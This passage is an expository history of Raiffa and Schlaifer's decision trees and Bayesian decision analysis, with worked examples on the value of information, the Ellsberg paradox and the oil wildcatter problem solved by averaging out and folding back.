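# Raiffa and Schlaifer's decision trees and the method of averaging out and folding back

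## Where the decision tree came from, 1944 to 1959

A decision tree is a diagram of a choice under uncertainty that shows options and chance events in time order. The decision maker chooses which branch to follow at each decision node. The branches at a chance node are the possible outcomes of an uncertain event, each with a probability. Analysts solve the tree by rollback, working from the far end to the beginning and taking an average at each chance node and the best branch at each decision node. Howard Raiffa, a mathematician, and Robert Schlaifer, an ancient historian who had turned to statistics, developed a method for analysing practical choices with this diagram at Harvard Business School in the late 1950s and the 1960s. Most of the ideas behind the method were older, and some were in bad repute among statisticians.

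### Money, utility and degrees of belief

Suppose a shop owner can order a seasonal line of goods. Strong demand would bring her a profit of $10,000 and weak demand a loss of $4,000; if she orders nothing, she gains and loses nothing. She puts the probability of strong demand at 0.4. The expected monetary value (EMV) of ordering is the average of the money payoffs, each weighted by its probability:

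0.4 × $10,000 + 0.6 × (−$4,000) = $1,600

That is better than zero, so an owner who goes by EMV places the order.

An owner whom a $4,000 loss would ruin might sensibly refuse to order the goods. As Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004) recount in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, Daniel Bernoulli saw in 1738 that people who buy insurance do not go by expected money, and he proposed averaging utility instead. In its modern sense, utility is a number for each outcome, chosen so that a person's preferences among gambles follow the expected value of those numbers. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947, in an appendix to the second edition of their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences satisfy a few consistency axioms. To find the owner's utilities, an analyst can assign 1 to the $10,000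 profit and 0 to the $4,000 loss, then ask what chance of the profit, with the loss as the alternative, she would find exactly as good as not ordering. If she answers 0.5, not ordering has a utility of 0.5. Ordering has an expected utility of only 0.4, so she should not order.

The owner has no long run of identical seasons from which to calculate her 0.4, so it is a subjective probability, a degree of belief that obeys the rules of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti showed around 1930 how to infer such numbers from a person's choices among gambles, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard J. Savage derived probabilities and utilities together from one set of axioms. Few statisticians of the time wanted to use subjective probabilities. The dominant school defined probability as the limit of a frequency over many trials. Its most famous member, Ronald Fisher, said the older method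 of reasoning from data back to causes was "founded upon an error, and must be wholly rejected" (quoted in Cabantous and Gond, 2015, *The Resistible Rise of Bayesian Thinking in Management*).

That older method rests on Bayes' theorem, which Thomas Bayes's friend Richard Price published in 1763, after Bayes's death. It links the probability of a hypothesis before some evidence (the prior) to its probability afterwards (the posterior). Say the owner puts a few items on trial display and they sell out. She thinks a sell-out has probability 0.8 if demand is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Then:

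P(strong | sell-out) = (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.32 / 0.50 = 0.64

The EMV of ordering rises to $4,960. Its expected utility is now 0.64, above the 0.5 for staying put, so even the cautious owner orders.

### Game trees and games against Nature

The decision tree came from game theory. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern described a game in what they called extensive form, which sets out in full who moves when, what each player knows at that point, and where chance intervenes. Harold Kuhn recast the definition in 1953 as an explicit tree. Raiffa and the psychologist Duncan Luce used such trees in *Games and Decisions* (1957), with nodes for the players and nodes for chance. In a conversation published as *The Early Statistical Years* (2008), Raiffa told the statistician Stephen Fienberg that every chance node in those trees had an objective probability that all the players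 knew, like the odds of a die.

*From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) traces how Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, rebuilt statistics between 1939 and 1950 as a theory of how to choose actions. A problem in this theory has a set of possible actions, a set of possible states of the world, a loss for each action in each state, and an experiment whose result depends on the true state. The statistician looks for a decision function, a rule that assigns an action to each possible result of the experiment. From 1945 Wald treated the problem as a game in which the statistician's opponent, Nature, picks the state.

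The shop owner with her trial display has four such rules:

| Rule | Average profit if demand is strong | Average profit if demand is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Always order | $10,000 | −$4,000 |
| Order only if the display sells out | $8,000 | −$1,200 |
| Order only if it does not sell out | $2,000 | −$2,800 |
| Never order | $0 | $0 |

Ordering only when the display fails to sell out is never the best rule, because ordering only after a sell-out does better whether demand is strong or weak. Each of the other rules is best for some prior probability of strong demand. Never ordering is best below about 0.13, always ordering is best above about 0.58, and ordering only after a sell-out is best in between. Wald's complete class theorem of 1947 generalized this by showing that, under broad conditions, for any rule there is a Bayesian rule (one that is best for some prior) that does at least as well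 in every state.

So a statistician can confine the search to Bayesian rules without believing in any particular prior, and Wald went no further than that. He treated priors as merely mathematical tools and, as Giocoli shows, repeatedly denied that his theory needed a real one. To choose among the remaining rules, he tentatively favoured minimax, which picks the rule with the smallest worst-case average loss. If loss means the shortfall from the best action in each state, the worst-case average loss is $4,000 for always ordering, $10,000 for never ordering and $2,000 for following the display. Minimax therefore favours following the display, and it doesn't use the owner's 0.4.

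### Raiffa changes his mind

Raiffa learned Wald's theory at the University of Michigan, where he gave seminars on it because its proofs relied on game theory. Wald died in an air crash in December 1950, and Columbia hired Raiffa to teach Wald's doctoral students, who, he admitted, knew more statistics than he did. He also taught the basic course, which followed Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. Their tests and confidence intervals come with guarantees about how often a procedure will err in repeated use. Raiffa had already departed from their approach without noticing. In a 1950 report on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players who each choose wisely both do badly, he had assigned his own probabilities to how other people would play and worked out his best reply.

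A 1954 paper by Herman Chernoff turned the lapse into a conviction. In it, Chernoff argued that someone wholly ignorant of the state of the world should treat all states as equally probable. Luce and Raiffa found the axioms behind that argument unappealing (Sinn 1980), but one axiom, the sure-thing principle, which Chernoff credited to Herman Rubin, won Raiffa over completely. It holds that circumstances in which two options turn out alike should not affect the choice between them. Once a sample is in, the samples that might have occurred but did not are such circumstances, yet Neyman and Pearson's theory required the statistician to consider them.

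In his conversation with Fienberg, Raiffa gave an example with an unknown proportion *p* of successes. Ten trials give nine failures and then a success. One experimenter had planned to run exactly ten trials, and another had planned to continue until the first success. Under both plans, the probability of that sequence is (1 − *p*)⁹*p*. Read as a function of *p*, with the data held fixed, this expression is the likelihood, which is all that the data contribute to Bayes' theorem. If *p* must be either 1/2 or 1/10, and the two are equally probable beforehand, the likelihoods are about 0.00098 and 0.0387. The posterior probability of 1/10 is then about 0.975 under either plan.

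A one-sided test of the hypothesis *p* = 1/2 against smaller values gives two answers, depending on the sampling plan. The tester computes the probability of a success rate this low or lower if the hypothesis is true. With ten trials planned, that means no success or one success, which covers 1 + 10 of the 1,024 equally likely sequences and has probability 11/1024, or about 0.011. With sampling until the first success, it means that the first nine trials all fail, which has probability 1/512, or about 0.002. At the customary 1 percent level, the second experimenter rejects the hypothesis and the first does not, though both saw the same ten results.

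A classical statistician would defend the difference. The 1 percent guarantees that people who use the procedure will reject true hypotheses no more than one time in a hundred, and that guarantee depends on every result the procedure could have produced. Only the ten-trial plan allowed the lone success to fall in any of the ten places. Ignoring the plan also invites abuse. An experimenter who keeps sampling until the figures look significant, and then reports them as if the sample size had been set in advance, can eventually reject almost any true hypothesis. Raiffa had warned against this "optional stopping" at Columbia but later came to think it was not a danger.

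The example forces a choice between two aims, but it does not refute the classical school. A body that must oversee thousands of experimenters has good reason to care about error rates. The shop owner has one sample and one order to place, and it is hard to see why results she never got should matter to her. Raiffa's problems were like hers. He typically asked how much of a product to stock when demand is unknown, while his colleagues cared about inference from observations to parameters. They regarded judgmental probabilities as an intrusion into science, and he kept his conversion quiet. His memoir, *Decision Analysis* (2002), describes him as a "closet subjectivist". By his own account, he read Savage only after this conversion.

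### Schlaifer and the Business School

Schlaifer reached the same position without converting from another. He had trained in Greek and ancient history, and according to an obituary in Harvard's student newspaper, *B-School Professor Schlaifer Dies at 79* (1994), he taught economics, history and physics at the university from 1940 to 1943. During the war he wrote up technical reports for an underwater laboratory, and afterwards he wrote a large study of aircraft engines. The Business School hired him without a fixed specialty. When its only statistician retired, Schlaifer took over the course, though he had studied only one term of calculus.

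Schlaifer prepared by reading Fisher, Neyman and Pearson, and decided that they did not address a businessman's main problem, how to act under uncertainty. So he worked out his own course around the subjective probabilities of experienced managers. According to Raiffa, he had read neither Wald nor Savage, and Savage later confirmed in print that Schlaifer had developed his ideas independently. The course led to a 732-page textbook, *Probability and Statistics for Business Decisions* (1959), subtitled "an introduction to managerial economics under uncertainty".

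Raiffa arrived in 1957 on a joint appointment with Harvard's new statistics department, where he expected to spend most of his time. He changed his plans because of the case method. Business students prepared two or three cases a day, most of them real decisions with several uncertainties and conflicting objectives, and Raiffa felt he had "the wrong set of tools" for them. He also met Schlaifer, whom he taught calculus and then linear algebra. Schlaifer would learn a technique in the morning and show Raiffa a use for it in the afternoon.

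The students were bright, but many knew little mathematics, and Raiffa found that they could not follow an analysis without a picture. He took the game tree, removed the other players, and based the probabilities at the chance nodes on the decision maker's own judgment. Soon he could not formulate a problem without drawing a tree, and people called him "Mr. Decision Tree".

Raiffa explains in his memoir why he had never drawn such trees when teaching elementary statistics at Columbia. In the standard statistical problem, the decision maker chooses an experiment, sees its result, acts, and then learns the truth. The classical school allowed probabilities for results given an assumed truth, but none for the truth itself. Without a prior, a classical statistician could not assign probabilities at either chance node in that sequence or take an average there, so the diagram would have been useless.

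### Who drew the first one?

In *A New Pruning Method for Solving Decision Trees and Game Trees* (1995), Shenoy credits the decision tree to Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and derives it from von Neumann and Morgenstern's extensive form. He also identifies a change in the order of events that Raiffa does not mention in his recollections. When a physician sees a symptom and must decide whether to treat, a game tree can follow the order of causes, from disease to symptom to treatment, and mark the nodes that the physician cannot tell apart. A decision tree follows the order in which the physician learns things, so the symptom comes first and the disease last. In Shenoy's example, 10 percent of patients have the disease, but the decision tree uses the probability of disease among patients with the symptom, about 19.5 percent, which has to be calculated with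 Bayes' theorem before the tree can be finished.

In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern worked backwards to find the value of games in which the players see every earlier move. They took a maximum at one player's moves, a minimum at the opponent's and a weighted average at chance moves. Without the opponent's moves, this is the same calculation as averaging out and folding back. In 1949, Kenneth Arrow, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick solved Wald's problems of when to stop sampling by reasoning backwards from a last permitted stage. Richard Bellman's *Dynamic Programming* (1957) made the principle general.

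Schlaifer's 1959 textbook has a good claim to being the first Bayesian treatment of business decisions, but a much weaker claim to introducing the decision tree. Smith and von Winterfeldt describe the book by its Bayesian principles and do not mention decision trees until they discuss Raiffa's 1968 lectures. Raiffa describes the tree as his own adaptation, made for his classes, but he gives no year for the first one and was recalling events from four decades earlier. Most likely, he began drawing decision trees for Business School students soon after 1957 and the 1961 book put a schematic version into print. The name took longer to spread. In 1964, John Magee still introduced the "decision tree" to readers of the *Harvard Business Review* as a recently developed concept, in *Decision Trees for Decision Making*.

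## The 1961 book: whether to gather evidence before acting

A manager who is unsure about launching a product can decide now or pay for a survey first. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, reissued in 2000) is mainly about such choices. According to its foreword, the aim is to make utility and subjective probability usable in the economics of ordinary sampling problems. Raiffa recalls that even statisticians who sympathised with the subjective approach thought it too complicated to use, and that he and Schlaifer set out in 1958 to prove them wrong. They produced a compendium of results for specialists, built around one schematic tree.

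### Four moves

The tree has four moves:

1. The decision maker chooses an experiment, *e*. Acting at once, with no experiment, is one of the options.
2. Chance supplies the result, *z*.
3. The decision maker chooses an act, *a*.
4. Chance reveals the true state, *θ*.

Each path through the tree ends in a utility, *u*(*e*, *z*, *a*, *θ*), which takes in both the outcome of the act and the cost of the experiment. The value of the best plan is:

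max over *e* of E[*z*|*e*] of max over *a* of E[*θ*|*z*,*e*] of *u*(*e*, *z*, *a*, *θ*)

Here E[*z*|*e*] means the average over the possible results of the experiment, and E[*θ*|*z*,*e*] means the average over the possible states, given the result. For each experiment, the formula takes the expected utility of the best act after each possible result and averages these utilities over the results. The best experiment is the one with the highest average. Rollback evaluates the formula from right to left. The choice of act is inside the average over results because the decision maker will know the result when choosing.

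The averages at moves 2 and 4 both depend on a prior, which classical statisticians refused to supply, so they did not use the tree. For move 2, the analyst finds the probability of each result by averaging its probabilities in the possible states, weighted by the prior. For move 4, the analyst uses Bayes' theorem to turn the same prior into a posterior.

### Updating by addition

In an invented example, a manager is deciding whether to launch a product. Launching will pay (100*p* − 25) thousand dollars, where *p* is the share of customers who buy, so it breaks even at *p* = 0.25. Not launching pays nothing. The manager chooses by expected monetary value, and her prior on *p* is Beta(2,8).

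A Beta(*m*,*n*) distribution has a density proportional to *p*ᵐ⁻¹(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ and a mean of *m*/(*m* + *n*). Her distribution therefore has a mean of 0.2, and a launch has an expected value of 20 − 25 = −5, a loss of $5,000, so she should not launch if she must decide now.

Suppose she first asks one typical customer, who answers truthfully. The likelihood is *p* for a yes and 1 − *p* for a no. Multiplying the prior density by *p* raises the first exponent by one, which gives Beta(3,8). Multiplying by 1 − *p* gives Beta(2,9). In general, each yes adds one to *m* and each no adds one to *n*. The Beta is a conjugate prior for yes-or-no data, which means the posterior is also a Beta, so the manager can update by adding instead of working out an integral.

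The method works when a fixed number of summary figures, called sufficient statistics, contain all the information a sample gives about the unknown quantity, however large the sample. Here the counts of yes and no are enough. The book's later chapters cover other standard cases, including Poisson processes (events that occur at random at a steady rate), normally distributed measurements and regression.

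The sum *m* + *n* shows how firmly she holds her opinion. Beta(20,80) also has a mean of 0.2, but a single yes would move it only to about 0.208. Beta distributions are convenient, but real opinions need not fit one. A manager who thinks that the product will either flop at 10 percent or catch on at 40 percent would do better to work with those two figures.

### What an answer is worth

Before asking a customer, the manager can list what she might come to believe. The customer will say yes with probability 0.2, which would raise the manager's mean to 3/11, or about 0.273. The customer will say no with probability 0.8, which would lower it to 2/11, or about 0.182. Schlaifer called this distribution of the unknown posterior mean "preposterior", and Raiffa told Fienberg that their students changed the word to "preposterous".

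After a yes, a launch has an expected value of about $2,273, so she launches. After a no, it would lose about $6,818 on average, so she does not. Her expected value if she asks first is:

0.2 × $2,273 + 0.8 × $0 ≈ $455

Without the answer she would get nothing, so the answer is worth about $455. This is the value of information, the rise in expected value from learning something before choosing, not counting the cost of learning it. It can't be negative for someone who maximises expected value, because she can ignore what she learns.

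A second answer adds nothing, because it never leads her to an act strictly better than the one she would have chosen after the first. If both customers say yes, she launches, and if both say no, she doesn't, just as she would have after the first answer alone. If they disagree, her distribution is Beta(3,9), with a mean of exactly 0.25, so launching and not launching are equally good.

It would be a mistake to conclude that one answer is enough. If each costs $200 and she must fix the number in advance, the choice at move 1 looks like this:

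| Customers asked | Value of the answers | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 1 | $455 | $200 | $255 |
| 2 | $455 | $400 | $55 |
| 3 | $874 | $600 | $274 |
| 4 | $1,144 | $800 | $344 |
| 5 | $1,264 | $1,000 | $264 |

Asking four customers is best here. A manager who added customers one at a time, and stopped as soon as the next answer was worth less than it cost, would have asked only one.

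If she could learn *p* exactly, she would launch only when it exceeded 0.25, and her expected value would be about $3,003. No survey can be worth more than that. The same figure is her expected opportunity loss from not launching, the average amount by which that act falls short of the best act for the true *p*.

The owner can subtract the cost of the survey at the end because she judges her options by expected money. Much of the book makes the corresponding assumption that the utility of the sampling and the utility of the final act add. They might not add for an owner close to ruin, since the $200 spent on the survey could matter more after a failed launch than after a successful one. Such an owner would have to work out the utility of the combined result at the end of every path.

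### Comparing whole strategies

Raiffa and Schlaifer called this stage-by-stage method the extensive form of analysis. The alternative, the normal form, compares complete strategies. Wald worked this way, and the table of the shop owner's four ordering rules is an example. A strategy has to cover every contingency. In the lecture notes *Foundations and Tools for Operations Research and the Management Sciences*, Raiffa's test for this is that an agent with only your written instructions should never have to come back and ask what to do.

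With one customer to ask, the manager has four strategies: always launch, never launch, launch only after a yes, and launch only after a no. For a given *p*, launching only after a yes pays *p*(100*p* − 25) thousand dollars on average. This is a gain if *p* is above 0.25 and a loss if it is below, with the largest loss, about $1,560, at *p* = 0.125. Never launching always pays zero. A classical statistician can accept these calculations because they use no prior. But neither strategy is better for every *p*, so the manager needs another basis for choosing between them.

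If she uses her prior, she averages the formula over Beta(2,8). The mean of *p*² is 6/110, and 100 × 6/110 − 25 × 0.2 is about 0.455, or $455 again. The two forms always agree for someone who maximises expected utility with a single prior, but the normal form takes much more work. With ten customers there are eleven possible counts of yes, so the normal form involves comparing 2,048 strategies, while the extensive form requires eleven choices between launching and not launching. Schlaifer refused to teach the classical theory at all, and Raiffa told Fienberg that normal-form analysis was as close to it as he could push Schlaifer.

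### When the probabilities seem unknown

How firmly the manager holds her opinion affects what she should pay for evidence, but not the value of acting now. An immediate launch loses $5,000 on average under either Beta(2,8) or Beta(20,80), but one customer's answer is worth $455 under the first and nothing under the second. In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg argued in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* that reasonable people also let their confidence in a probability affect which act they choose.

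Daniel Ellsberg imagined two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. One has exactly 50 of each colour, and the other has an unknown mixture. A correct bet on the colour of a ball pays $100. Most people he asked did not care which colour they bet on within either urn, yet they preferred to bet on red from the known urn rather than the unknown one, and likewise for black. No probabilities fit these choices, because red and black would both have to be more probable in the known urn than in the unknown one, and the two probabilities for each urn must add up to 1.

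Ellsberg called what people were avoiding "ambiguity", a quality of information that depends on its amount, type, reliability and "unanimity". His evidence came from questioning people informally, often distinguished colleagues. Schlaifer kept to the axioms. Raiffa's intuition went against them, but he felt guilty and analysed the problem further. Savage, who had written the axioms, violated them and stood by his choice on reflection.

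Raiffa replied in the same journal issue. Toss a fair coin, he suggested, and bet on red from the unknown urn if it lands heads and on black if it lands tails. Suppose the urn holds *r* red balls. The chance of winning is then:

½ × *r*/100 + ½ × (100 − *r*)/100 = ½

Anyone free to choose the colour can do so by flipping a coin, which gives an even chance of winning whatever the unknown urn holds, so there is no reason to pay extra for the known one. In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) strengthen the argument by giving the known urn only 49 winning balls. A bet on it then wins 49 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for using the coin to bet on the unknown urn.

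Ellsberg reasonably replied in a footnote that his questions never let people choose both the urn and the colour, as some of Raiffa's experiments with students did. An exercise in Raiffa's lecture notes likewise has the reader pick a colour and then say how much a draw from each urn would be worth. Ellsberg agreed that a coin might well change people's answers if they could choose the colour. In his 1962 doctoral thesis, he argued that Raiffa had either altered the problem or relied on preferences in the altered problem that people need not share.

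A further difficulty is that once the coin shows heads, the chooser holds a plain bet on red from the unknown urn, which she likes less than a bet on the known urn. As Kuzmics and colleagues observe, she will want to toss again and may end up betting on the known urn. The strategy "toss and obey the coin" has a known one-half chance of winning in normal form, but in extensive form she reconsiders after the toss and abandons it. The two forms lead to the same choice for a Bayesian but can lead to different choices for someone averse to ambiguity, so Raiffa's reply works only if she can commit to obeying the coin.

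The experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues supports this. Participants could bet on a colour that made up 49 of the 100 balls in one urn, or on either colour in an urn whose mix was unknown. Some could also choose a bet that a third party would settle by tossing a coin after the draw. Within each group, some people watched two videos, one explaining that the coin bet wins half the time whichever ball is drawn, and the other that there is no longer a known chance of winning once the coin has landed. When the coin bet was available, 23 percent of those who saw both videos chose the known urn, compared with 37 percent of those who saw neither. When people could only imagine a toss, the share was 58 percent with the videos and 45 percent without. Neither difference is statistically significant at the 5 percent level by itself. The difference between 58 and 23 percent easily is, but the researchers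 thought of that comparison only after seeing the data.

So the coin is a good reply to someone who can pick either colour and commit to the result. It helps the launch manager much less, because no act would pay her as much if customers stay away as a launch would if they buy. Raiffa could still defend her single prior by appealing to Savage's axioms, but that leads back to the question of whether the axioms bind everyone. Ellsberg thought them "eminently reasonable" but not "uniquely reasonable" (Zappia, 2015, *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox*), and he took Raiffa and Schlaifer to be making the stronger claim in their book. Savage did not rebut him in print. His letters, examined in *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities* (Zappia, 2021), show that he was willing to consider revised axioms if a critic could supply a rigorous set.

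Bradley (2015) keeps Bayesian probabilities but drops the assumption that the value of a chance rises in proportion to its size. If each further increase in the chance of winning is worth a little less than the last, an urn that might offer a 0.2 or a 0.8 chance is worth less than one known to offer a 0.5 chance. On this account, most of Ellsberg's respondents were not making a mistake about probability.

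### A small first printing

The Business School's research division published the 1961 book, its first mathematical publication. Raiffa guessed that it sold about 300 copies. Savage reviewed the manuscript very favourably but disliked the notation, which he called "dazzlingly intricate". In the book, a tilde over a symbol marks an uncertain quantity, one prime marks a prior value, two primes mark a posterior one, and a bar marks a mean. Raiffa took responsibility for the "hieroglyphics" and said they helped him recover the theory after long periods away from it.

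The book reached more readers through paperback editions from MIT Press in 1968 and Wiley in 2000. Fienberg recalled that the MIT edition mattered a good deal to statisticians who wanted to use conjugate priors outside decision theory. In the same conversation, the statistician Rob Kass said the book had clearly influenced Morris DeGroot's text on statistical decisions, published about a decade later.

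Special cases of conjugate priors went back at least to the nineteenth century, but Fienberg had found no source before the 1961 book that set out the approach in full generality. Raiffa accepted the credit, though he thought the step "pretty obvious" for anyone who wanted a systematic Bayesian method that updated by algebra. The achievement was probably working out so many standard cases in one scheme, more than any single discovery.

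With their colleague John Pratt, Raiffa and Schlaifer then wrote a more approachable version for the classroom, which circulated in a preliminary edition from 1965. They left it unfinished for decades because they no longer believed that the four-move tree was central. A typical business decision involved several uncertainties, many of which could not be sampled.

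## The 1968 lectures: averaging out and folding back

Raiffa learned from oil drilling that the four-move tree fitted many business decisions poorly. Jack Grayson, a doctoral student in finance at the Business School, was describing how oil wildcatters, who drill in unproven ground, made their decisions. Raiffa got him to ask how they should make them. Raiffa told Fienberg that a wildcatter can learn from geological surveys, seismic soundings, experts and exploratory wells. An exploratory well is both a final act, because it may strike oil, and an experiment, because even a dry hole is evidence about the ground nearby. It therefore fits poorly into the four-move tree, which has separate places for acts and experiments. Wildcatters also form syndicates to share the risk, and a theory of sampling does not help them decide how much of a venture to keep.

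Grayson's *Decisions under uncertainty* (1960) grew out of this work. According to Novel Investor's reading notes, *Decisions Under Uncertainty by C. Jackson Grayson Jr*, Grayson found that operators relied most on judgment and hunch where the uncertainty was greatest. Only about one wildcat well in nine found any petroleum in 1956, and Grayson warned that drilling nine wells does not guarantee a success. If each well independently has a one-in-nine chance, all nine will be dry about 35 percent of the time, and an operator with little money may be ruined before finding petroleum. Grayson recommended drawing decision trees and using utilities in place of dollars.

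Raiffa dated Grayson's thesis to 1961–62, after Raiffa and Schlaifer had finished their book, but he must have misremembered. The dissertation dates from 1958, according to the American Oil & Gas Historical Society's *Decisions Under Uncertainty 1958 Manuscript*, which relays an owner's description of a typescript copy. So Raiffa probably knew of Grayson's problems while he was still writing about sampling. "I don't know why it took so long to make the shift," he told Fienberg. The owner also mentions numerous decision-tree diagrams, which would mean Grayson drew trees three years before the schematic tree of 1961.

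Before the subject became known as decision analysis, people called Raiffa's work "Decision-Tree Analysis", and in the early 1960s he and Schlaifer thought of themselves as managerial economists. Then Raiffa became interested in public health, clinical medicine and government policy, which had little to do with management. In 1964 he began teaching a graduate course in decision analysis in Harvard's economics department, and he prepared a book with the same title, *Decision Analysis: Introductory Lectures on Choices under Uncertainty* (1968). Much later he learned that Ronald Howard of Stanford had independently adopted the name. By Raiffa's account, Howard's 1966 paper was the first to use it in print.

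### Working from the end

The 1968 book covers choices under uncertainty in general, whether or not the decision maker can draw a sample. According to *Making Decisions with Belief Functions* (Strat, 2013), Raiffa asked the decision maker to list the options for gathering information and for acting, list the events that may occur, put the options and events in time order, value the consequences and judge the chances. Raiffa later regretted how little guidance the book gave on finding the options and objectives.

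Rollback then solves the tree:

1. At the end of each path, write its value, after subtracting any costs along the way.
2. On each branch of a chance node, write its probability, given everything that has happened on the path so far.
3. Find a node whose branches all end in values. If it is a chance node, average out: multiply each value by its probability, add the products, and put the total in place of the node.
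4. If it is a decision node, fold back: keep the branch with the highest value, strike out the others, and put that value in place of the node.
5. Repeat until only one value is left, at the start of the tree. The surviving branches are the best plan.

The calculation runs backwards because the value of an early choice depends on what the decision maker will do later. For example, the value of a seismic test depends on which results would lead the driller to drill. The last choice can be evaluated first because only chance events follow it.

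In an undated set of lecture notes, Raiffa introduced the idea with a puzzle about a drunkard. The man pays $1 to get into a bar, spends half of his remaining money there and pays $1 to get out. After doing this five times he is broke, and the puzzle is to find how much he started with. He left the last bar with nothing, so he had $1 before paying to get out, $2 before drinking and $3 before going in. Adding $1, doubling the result and adding another $1 for each earlier round gives $9, $21, $45 and finally $93, the amount he started with.

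Some trees have no last branch. Another exercise in the notes has an urn with ten balls numbered 1 to 10. A player can draw one ball for free and receive its number in dollars. Alternatively, she can pay $1 for a draw and then either take the number in dollars or return the ball and start over, paying again. She could go on forever, so there is no end to work back from. But every fresh start is the same problem and has the same value, *v*:

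*v* = −1 + average of max(*x*, *v*)

Here *x* is the number on the ball. The solution is *v* = 6. She should keep a 7 or higher and return a 5 or lower, and with a 6 she can do either. The free draw is worth only $5.50 on average, so she should pay.

### Looking before betting

Memorial University's *An Introduction to Inference* includes an urn problem known by Raiffa's name, which shows how a result can change the best act. Of 10,000 urns, 8,000 hold four red balls and six others, and 2,000 hold nine red balls and one other. The player faces one of these urns and must choose between two contracts. Contract 1 pays $28 if the urn is the common type and loses $32 if it is the rare type. Contract 2 loses $17 on the common type and pays $88 on the rare one. Without any evidence, Contract 1 is worth $16 on average and Contract 2 only $4.

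Suppose the player can draw two balls from the urn before choosing:

| Balls drawn | Probability | Chance that the urn is common | Best contract | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two red | 0.267 | 0.40 | 2 | $46.00 |
| One red | 0.467 | 0.914 | 1 | $22.86 |
| None red | 0.267 | 1 | 1 | $28.00 |

Averaging the last column gives $30.40, so with these payoffs the draw is worth $14.40. All of that comes from the two-red result, the only one that makes the player switch contracts.

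In Raiffa's lecture notes, the owner of Waco Wildcat Inc. has a similar choice about drilling. Raiffa called the picture of it a "decision flow chart". The owner can drill at once for an average gain of $30,000, or pay $25,000 for a test with three possible results. One result, with probability 0.4, would make drilling a losing venture, at an average of −$62,500. The others, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, would make it worth $70,000 and $200,000. Testing first is therefore worth:

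0.4 × $0 + 0.5 × $70,000 + 0.1 × $200,000 − $25,000 = $30,000

The test costs exactly what it is worth. The owner has millions in the bank and can reasonably decide by expected monetary value, so he can choose either plan.

### The oil wildcatter

Researchers still use a drilling problem from the 1968 book to try out new methods. *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (2026), for instance, reports experiments on versions in which the driller can choose among several tests. The figures below come from Harvard University's course adaptation, *The Oil Wildcatter*. Strat uses the same probabilities, and those in *Hybrid Influence Diagrams Using Mixtures of Truncated Exponentials* (2012) are consistent with them, so the probabilities may well go back to Raiffa.

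A wildcatter must decide whether to drill before his option on a site expires. After the $70,000 cost of drilling, a dry hole loses $70,000, a wet one gains $50,000 and a soaking one gains $200,000. For $10,000 he can first take seismic soundings, which will reveal no structure underground (a bad sign), an open structure (so-so) or a closed structure (very promising). His advisers give him these joint probabilities:

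| State | No structure | Open | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Wet | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Soaking | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

Drilling at once has an expected monetary value of:

0.5 × (−$70,000) + 0.3 × $50,000 + 0.2 × $200,000 = $20,000

The branch with the test needs the probability of each state given each result. To get these, he divides each entry by the total of its column. After an open structure, for example, the probability of a dry hole is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.429. He can then average out the drilling branches, leaving the fee aside for now:

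| Result | Dry | Wet | Soaking | Value of drilling | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No structure | 0.732 | 0.220 | 0.049 | −$30,488 | Do not drill |
| Open | 0.429 | 0.343 | 0.229 | $32,857 | Drill |
| Closed | 0.208 | 0.375 | 0.417 | $87,500 | Drill |

Folding back strikes out drilling after no structure and not drilling after the other two results. The last average, less the fee, is:

0.41 × $0 + 0.35 × $32,857 + 0.24 × $87,500 − $10,000 = $22,500

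A wildcatter who maximizes expected money should therefore test, then drill unless the soundings show no structure. Strat's tree gives the same plan and value. Before the test fee, the plan is worth $32,500, and the $12,500 it gains over drilling at once is the value of the information. This gain comes entirely from the 41 percent of cases in which the soundings show no structure and he avoids drilling at an average loss of $30,488.

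If he could learn the true state for free, he would drill only on a wet or soaking site and would make $55,000 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth $35,000, and he could have rejected any test that cost more than that without drawing its branches.

The method also includes some unnecessary arithmetic. The wildcatter divides by 0.35 to find the probabilities after an open structure, and later multiplies by 0.35 to average over the results. Shenoy proposed weighting each final payoff by the joint probability of its path instead. Drilling after an open structure then contributes −$10,500 + $6,000 + $16,000 = $11,500 to the total. Not drilling contributes zero, so the wildcatter still drills, and no division is needed.

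The problem is harder when the driller doesn't know all the probabilities. In a variation by Strat, the payoffs are the same, but the $10,000 test is electronic and shows a coloured light. Red, with probability 0.5, means the site is dry. Yellow, with probability 0.2, means it is dry or wet, and green, with probability 0.3, means it is wet or soaking. The probabilities within each pair are unknown, so Strat puts a range of values at those nodes instead of an average. Testing and then drilling only on green is worth between $5,000 and $50,000 after the fee, while drilling at once is worth between −$34,000 and $35,000.

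Although these ranges overlap, testing is better by at least $15,000 whatever the missing odds are. It saves an average of $35,000 by avoiding the sites that would show red, costs $10,000, and gives up at most $10,000 by not drilling on yellow. Only the choice after a yellow light depends on the missing odds. To make that choice, Strat asks for one more judgment, the probability that whatever is unknown will turn out in the driller's favour. If it is above about 0.58, the driller should drill on yellow too.

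### When the driller could go broke

The wildcatter in the Harvard handout has $100,000 in all. If he tests and follows the plan, he has a 20 percent chance of paying for both the test and a dry hole, which would leave him with $20,000. He wants to be cautious, and he describes his attitude to risk in three statements:

- He would just be willing to risk his whole $100,000 for an even chance of gaining $300,000.
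- He would exchange an even chance of gaining $300,000 or nothing for a sure gain of $100,000.
- He would pay $60,000 to insure against an even chance of losing everything.

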